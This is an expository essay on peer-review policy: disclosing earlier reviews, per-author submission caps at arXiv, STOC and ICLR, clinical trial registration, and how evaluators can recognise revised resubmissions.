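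More experienced reviewers might react less, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying the result to them. But about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were relatively junior volunteers, and every submission went to at least one of them. The trial also used a minimal record, with no old reviews and no explanation from the author of what had changed. A fuller record could soften the effect by showing that the author had fixed the problems, or strengthen it by repeating harsh criticism.

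Authors seem to expect old reviews to hurt their chances. ICFP, a programming conference, let authors attach them, but nobody did, and it removed the option in 2020. Editors are more favourable to disclosure. In a survey of general medical journals, 45% of editors wanted authors to disclose earlier rejections and 24% were opposed.

### Judging first and looking at the record afterwards

Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that editors could hide a paper's history during the early stages of review, so that reviewers form their own opinion first. The AISTATS conference did something similar in 2017 with reviews it obtained from other conferences, which senior committee members saw only after the initial reviewing. IJCAI did the opposite in 2020 and required authors to put the old reviews before the paper in the submitted file.

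Delaying the record protects only the first judgment. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw randomly generated scores presented as those of other reviewers. 47% of the reviewers changed their scores, and all but one of those who did moved towards the scores they had been shown. Grant reviewers often have to reach a consensus, so some may have changed their scores to cooperate rather than because they had changed their minds about the proposal.

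A conference that wants the full benefit of pooling should therefore lock each reviewer's first score and combine it with the earlier scores itself. Reviewers could still read the old reviews afterwards to check whether the author had dealt with the criticisms. This keeps the scores independent, but reviewers can no longer save time by starting from the known problems, which is one of the main reasons conferences give for sharing reviews.

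### Limits per author

The recent surge in AI-assisted papers has led several venues to limit how many papers each person can submit. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv, the largest server for papers that may not have been peer reviewed, has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026).

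*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains why arXiv introduced the cap. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many one person could submit, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who greatly exceeded the norm. AI tools have removed that natural limit. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it works out better rules and improves its moderation. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

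STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives as one reason that the committee can't discuss papers properly if it receives too many. The committee also expects more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about results they obtained with AI. STOC therefore requires a 20-to-30-minute video about each paper.

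Unlike a cap per paper, a limit per person can discourage weak submissions even when submitting is free, because each submission uses a slot that another paper could have taken. Suppose an author has one slot and two items, the weak one and one of quality 76. An attempt with the stronger item is worth 4.5 and one with the weak item 1.19, so the author doesn't submit the weak item. But an author whose only paper is the weak item will still submit it.

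Neither limit has reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

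These figures don't prove that the limits failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. One month is also too short to judge arXiv's policy, and STOC won't announce its decisions until February 2027. arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who wrote it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. STOC closes that gap by counting every author, but no limit per person can stop growth that comes from people submitting for the first time.

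ICLR's limit applies only to papers with no author on the program committee. In the previous year, the conference rejected a quarter of these papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate for papers with an author on the committee. But many were excellent, so a complete ban would have been a mistake. By STOC's count, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

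Avasthi objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of published science to the time its moderators can spare. AI tools can now help a careful researcher get from one result to the next in days, but the cap limits that researcher as much as someone who submits many thin papers. A cap that rose with an author's record of accepted papers would treat the two differently, but it would favour established authors over newcomers.

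### Recording attempts before anyone knows the result

Caps and attached reviews work only if the evaluator knows about earlier attempts. In medical research, the most important attempts may go unreported. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial, a company that runs 20 trials has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. A reader who sees only the apparently successful trial can't tell it from good evidence.

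Trial registration makes the failed attempts visible. Researchers enter each trial and its planned main outcome in a public database before the first patient joins. Readers can then see how many trials took place and whether the published outcome was the planned one. If they have all the results, they can pool them, as the evaluator that averages every score does. Leading medical journals have required advance registration since 2005, and a 2007 US law requires many trials to report their results publicly, normally within a year of completion.

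Compliance has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American rules, only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Registration was also often poor in the early years. Mathieu and colleagues found in 2009 that fewer than half of 323 published trials had been adequately registered in advance, and that 31% of the adequately registered trials had discrepancies between their registered and published outcomes.

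An incomplete register is still useful because readers can see that a trial with no results exists and ask what happened to it. They can't do that with a trial that was never registered, so registration works best when journals or regulators refuse to consider unregistered evidence.

STOC's new rules create a similar record for papers, although that isn't their stated purpose. The conference makes every submission public under the authors' names, so a later conference can check whether STOC has already considered a paper. ICLR has published its reviews of rejected papers since 2017.

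### Recognising a revised item

All these records need a rule for when two versions count as the same item. If the rule requires identical text, an author can avoid a match by changing a word, as analysts did with Diffix's sticky noise. Matching by topic or author makes this harder but can punish real improvement. Suppose an author responds to a rejection by raising an item's quality from 64 to 76. A memoryless evaluator would pass the new version 88.5% of the time, while one that averages the new score with the old would pass it only about 44% of the time.

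An evaluator could start a new record whenever a revision is substantial, but someone has to decide which revisions qualify. It could also give recent scores more weight, which would let improved items recover sooner but make luck matter more. Asking authors to declare earlier submissions and list their changes, as NeurIPS did in 2020, gives the evaluator better information but depends on authors being honest.

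Recognition doesn't have to be perfect if attempts are slow or costly. In the running example, an edited version of the weak item has an 11.5% chance of passing if the evaluator takes it for a new item and a 1.8% chance if the evaluator recognises it. The break-even chance of passing is 7%, so the evaluator only has to recognise slightly less than half of such versions to make another attempt not worth making.

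Fast, free verdicts and automatic rewriting make the problem much harder. If one rewrite in ten goes unrecognized, a submitter who makes 100 gets about ten new evaluations and roughly a 70% chance of acceptance. Limiting attempts per person would prevent this, provided the submitter can't return under a new name.
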